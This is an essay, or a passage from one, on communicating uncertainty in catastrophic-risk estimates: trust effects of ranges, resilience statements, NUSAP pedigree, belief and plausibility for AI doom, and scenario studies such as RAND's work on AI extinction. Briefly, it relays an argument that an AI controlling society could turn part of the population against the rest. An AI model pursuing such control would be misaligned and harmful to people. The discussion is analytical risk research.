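Reporting disagreement between experts may also lower their credibility. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* covers 48 experiments and finds that most of the negative effects come from studies that presented uncertainty as disagreement between scientists. In one of the experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), participants rated the credibility of sources on a medicine at 38 on average when the sources conflicted and 49 when their information was ambiguous, a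 difference of half a standard deviation. The average effect is probably smaller. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that reporting disagreement lowered credibility by 0.12 standard deviations. It would be hard to justify hiding real disagreement to avoid such a small loss.

Interactive trees let readers enter their own numbers. A website launched in 2026 to map the debate over AI doom asks whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely, whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has any model of the harm it causes, and whether it expects that harm. The site calculates a total from the user's answers and shows how sensitive it is to each one. It can also compare two people and show which answers would bring their totals closer if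 one person adopted the other's answer. Agreeing on a single question sometimes widens the gap. If an optimist is more pessimistic than a pessimist on just one question, the pessimist becomes even more pessimistic overall by adopting the optimist's answer to it.

Users can change every number in the tree but not the questions. One early commenter thought the question about the AI's model of the harm was irrelevant, and wanted questions about how fast AI would advance and how governments would respond. The site also offers ready-made worldviews for prominent people, generated by an AI from their public statements. Those people have not endorsed them. The developers say building the tree made them take more seriously the possibility that a well-intentioned AI causes a catastrophe by mistake. This suggests that building a tree is instructive, but it isn't evidence of what other people learn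 from using one.

### Do ranges reduce trust?

Analysts and journalists often leave uncertainty out because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first experiment, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

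The table gives the average effects across the online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone:

| | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

On the BBC website, adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, but had no statistically significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

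Those numbers describe the present, but a risk estimate is about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of number in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26 points. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the source. In a second study, some of the 2,309 British participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly affect their trust in the forecast or its source.

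*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 28 studies, 23 of which found no significant effect on trust. Fear of losing trust is therefore a weak reason to leave out a range. In a University of Cambridge announcement of the 2020 results, co-author Alexandra Freeman recommends putting the minimum and maximum in brackets after an estimate.

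Readers can trust an estimate without understanding how uncertain it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, participants' views of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. People seem to notice that there is a range without paying much attention to its width, perhaps because they have nothing to compare it with. The ends of the COVID-19 ranges differed by a factor of about three, while those of the three-step example differ by a factor of 190. A reader could easily take both to mean "somewhat uncertain". An expert who gives an honestly wide range may also be at a disadvantage, since *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) reports that people may prefer advice with a narrow range.

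None of these experiments tested a range that came from contested assumptions about an unprecedented event. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the evidence behind it. They studied only the direct kind.

### Stating how resilient an estimate is

Gregory Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that replacing "12%" with "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely" because one is unsure throws away information. He suggests keeping the precise estimate and adding how resilient it is, meaning how much it would probably change with new evidence or further thought. An example is "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by six percentage points".

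Lewis cites forecasting research in which rounding probabilities into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters less accurate. The loss was only about 1% for typical forecasters, but rounding errors compound in a layered estimate. If three steps each have a probability of 12% and the analyst rounds each to 10%, the product is 42% too low.

For a one-off event, a statement of resilience is also less ambiguous than a range, because it describes how far a credence could move. In the three-step example, the expert could say that her estimate is 3.6% and that a conclusive study of C would move it to 0.4% or 6.8%. This is more informative than "3.6%, give or take 5 points" because it specifies the evidence that would change her estimate.

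An expert's estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the values she thinks it might move to. If she expects her estimate of 3.6% either to double to 7.2% or to halve to 1.8%, she must think halving is twice as likely, because only those weights give an average of 3.6%. If she thought the two equally likely, her estimate should already be 4.5%.

One commenter objected that a precise number makes the speaker sound like an expert. A stranger who hears "a 12.4% chance of famine" will probably assume the speaker knows a lot about famines, even if a disclaimer follows. Statements of resilience are also long, and they are easy to make carelessly, because few people record how far their estimates move after five more hours of work. Lewis offers no experiment on how readers interpret them. Research on numerical ranges gives some reason to expect that these statements would not damage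 trust, but some reason to doubt that readers would notice the difference between six points and two.

### Rating the evidence beside the number

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two scales to describe uncertainty. Its likelihood scale translates probabilities into phrases, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and how far experts agree. Two events can therefore have the same likelihood but different levels of confidence, such as heads on a coin known to be fair and heads on a coin whose bias is unknown.

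The likelihood scale works poorly for catastrophic risks. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so a risk of one in 200 gets the same description as a risk of one in a billion. Readers also misjudge the phrases and tend to take "very likely" to mean 65% to 75%. The confidence scale is more useful here, but it doesn't show how far or in which direction a low-confidence estimate might be wrong.

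The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a more detailed scheme called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In the three-step example, the numeral is 3.6, the unit is per cent and the spread is 0.08 to 15.2. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is. The pedigree describes how someone produced it, with scores from 0 to 4 on criteria such as the underlying theory, the data and acceptance by peers. For data, experiments score 4, historical records 3, calculated values 2, educated guesses 1 and uneducated guesses 0.

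In the model of inadvertent nuclear war, the rate of false alarms would score 3 for data, and the probability that a leader launches in a crisis would score 1 at most. Some users of NUSAP plot each input's pedigree against its influence on the result. This improves on a variance chart alone because it shows which influential inputs have weak evidence. The scores are only ranks, so averaging them across criteria or steps is misleading. A branch with scores of 4, 4 and 0 has the same average as one with scores of 3, 3 and 2, even though the step scored 0 is a pure guess.

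Readers respond to ratings of evidence. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* reports two randomised trials, the first with 949 participants. People told that the evidence for a claim was low quality trusted the claim less and were less inclined to act on it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025) describes trials in Norway and the United States that gave participants information on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Participants were less likely to say they would wear glasses after reading about the uncertainty of the evidence. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language description reduced trust in the information in Norway, but the effect in the United States was smaller and not significant.

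It is reasonable to put less trust in a poorly supported claim, so these results count in favour of such ratings. They also reveal a danger for warnings about catastrophe, because a reader who sees "3.6%, low confidence" may treat the risk as negligible, although weak evidence is no reason to think the true figure is lower. Whether readers make this mistake is an open question. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) notes that researchers know little about how people respond to deeper uncertainties that are hard to quantify, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019), from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), calls the whole subject under-researched.

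### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Andrew Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer defined in the 1970s. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance.

Lohn illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and wants to know whether the next roll will show a star. Belief is 1/6 because only one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6 because the three unseen faces might also have stars, and those faces account for the gap of 3/6.

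Unlike belief and plausibility, a probability requires an assumption about the unseen faces. Lohn's answer of 1/3 assumes that they resemble the visible ones, a third of which have stars. If each unseen face instead had a 50% chance of having a star, the probability would be 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, or 42%.

Lohn writes each expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn then calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. An expert who gives a 25% probability might therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost no evidence either way and a plausibility (evidence for plus ignorance) of 99.7%. A policymaker would want to know which she meant. In the second case, the 25% assumes that her ignorance would split in the same 1:3 ratio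 as her evidence. Splitting it evenly would give a probability of about 50%.

Combining experts is more difficult. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another assigns 20% and 80%. Neither admits any ignorance. Multiplying their numbers gives three results:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
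- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%, and plausibility is also 4.2% because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

The results also depend on what the experts meant by the rest of their 100%. If the first expert's 85% and the second's 80% represent ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe, nothing contradicts anything. The only case without a catastrophe signal is the one in which both are ignorant, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so belief is 32%. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and treats the other 70% as ignorance:

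| Treatment of the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against, each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The rest is evidence against, each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

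The same two answers, 15% and 20%, therefore produce beliefs from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such varied results is an important shortcoming.

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure. This makes sense if the experts have independent evidence, because two separate sets of reasons to expect no catastrophe are stronger than one. But if both experts have read the same papers, the rule counts the same reasons twice. For that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives 17% here, the same as the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

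The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a more extreme example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain, although both thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this result but gives the tumour a belief of 0.01% and a plausibility of 100%, which is hardly more helpful.

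The inputs are no easier to elicit than probabilities. Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert has, but nobody knows how much information a judgement about human extinction requires. He accepts that these numbers may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice with. But he thinks it may sometimes be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claims.

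High plausibility is also a poor guide to action, because plausibility is high for anything that little evidence contradicts. Lohn expects that widespread ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy, but a government that responded to plausibility alone would have to prepare for almost every disaster anyone could imagine.

Lohn's most useful suggestion, which can be followed without the mathematics, is that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that the event will not. The answers could reveal disagreements that would not show up in a single number. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk could in principle have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, despite giving probabilities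 of 0.1% and 25%. They would then disagree only about the amount of evidence against it.

### Leaving out the headline probability

A scenario study describes how a catastrophe could happen and what would have to go wrong, without estimating its probability. The RAND Corporation's May 2025 scenario study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed for AI to wipe out, and looked for a scenario that would refute it. Vermeer says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible dangers than AI.

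A study like this can show which barriers stand in the way of a disaster and where to strengthen them, but it is as likely to miss branches as a layered estimate. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI in control of society would not need to hurry. It could turn part of the population against the rest, or take as long as it liked over some other plan. If so, the main question is whether AI could take control, and the difficulty of killing everyone quickly is much less reassuring.

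Probabilities also tend to reappear as words. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the study as finding that AI is currently "unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own. Readers have to guess whether "unlikely" means 20% or one in a million, and the claim still depends on the judgement that a number would have expressed.

Other scenario studies cover a wider range of futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios to inform decisions under deep uncertainty, including at least one in which AI progress plateaus. It leaves open how much weight to give each.

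In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts simulate each available option under many combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They can then improve the option or choose one that does acceptably well in most cases. Suppose the expert in the three-step example is again considering a safeguard that removes the whole risk and costs 2% of the loss at stake. Going without it is more expensive in three of the eight combinations, those where C is high and at least one of A and B is also high. People can discuss whether those conditions are realistic without first agreeing on a probability.

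Analysts often choose between options by comparing regret, the difference between the expected loss from an option and the expected loss from the best option in the same circumstances. If the expert buys the safeguard and the risk is only 0.08%, her regret is 1.9% of the loss at stake. If she doesn't buy it and the risk is 15.2%, her regret is 13.2% of the loss at stake. Buying therefore minimises her largest possible regret.

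Critics reply that the decision still implies a probability. If the aim is to minimise expected loss, anyone who buys the safeguard for 2% is treating the risk as at least 2%, and anyone who refuses is treating it as lower. The regret rule implies a probability too. It favours buying at any price up to 7.6%, midway between the lowest and highest risks, so someone who follows it acts as though the risk were 7.6%, about twice the expert's own estimate. That figure depends only on the ends of the range, which are usually the least reliable part of an elicitation. If the expert doubled C's upper value to 0.76, the figure would rise to 15%.

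Touzet and colleagues likewise write, more generally, that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs between risks, costs and benefits. They also describe a compromise, semi-quantitative estimation, which assigns scores to qualitative ratings. For example, the UK's National Risk Register places risks such as pandemics and cyber attacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

The reply is convincing for a safeguard with a price, but a decision shows only whether the implied probability is above or below a threshold, and that threshold depends on how bad the decision-maker thinks the catastrophe would be. Someone may also refuse a safeguard on principle, whatever the risk. Scenarios are still useful before anyone has to choose, when the main task is to find routes to catastrophe and safeguards nobody has thought of.

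### The three-step example on one page

A summary for someone deciding about the safeguard should give the mean, followed by a numerical range instead of a verbal caveat. It should also show which assumptions matter, what supports each one and what would change the estimate. Variance shares can go in a technical appendix, since the reader is choosing a safeguard rather than planning research.

Suppose the expert based A on records of similar events, B on a few partly comparable cases, and C on judgement alone. The page could read as follows:

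> The estimated probability of this catastrophe is 3.6%, or about one in 28 (between 0.08% and 15.2%, depending on the assumptions). It is one expert's judgement about an event that has never happened. The catastrophe requires three steps: A, then B, then C. The estimate depends mainly on how likely B and C are. The expert gives A a 60% probability and considers four cases equally likely. If B follows A 10% of the time, the risk is 0.1% if C follows 2% of the time and 2.3% if C follows 38% of the time. If B follows A 50% of the time, those risks become 0.6% and 11.4%. The probability of A is based on records of similar events, and new evidence about it could lower the overall estimate to 2.4% or raise it to 4.8%. For B, which is based on a few partly comparable cases, the range is 1.2% to 6.0%, and for C, which is based on judgement alone, it is 0.4% to 6.8%. These figures treat doubts about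 the three steps as unrelated. If a general optimism or pessimism influences all three, the estimate rises to about 5%. The figures also leave out a second route to the catastrophe, proposed by a colleague, which may be impossible or may add 10 percentage points to the risk. If those two possibilities are equally likely, the total is 8.6%. On the 3.6% estimate, a safeguard that removes the risk from A, B and C and costs 2% of the loss at stake is worth buying, but it would not be if new evidence put the probability of C below 11%.
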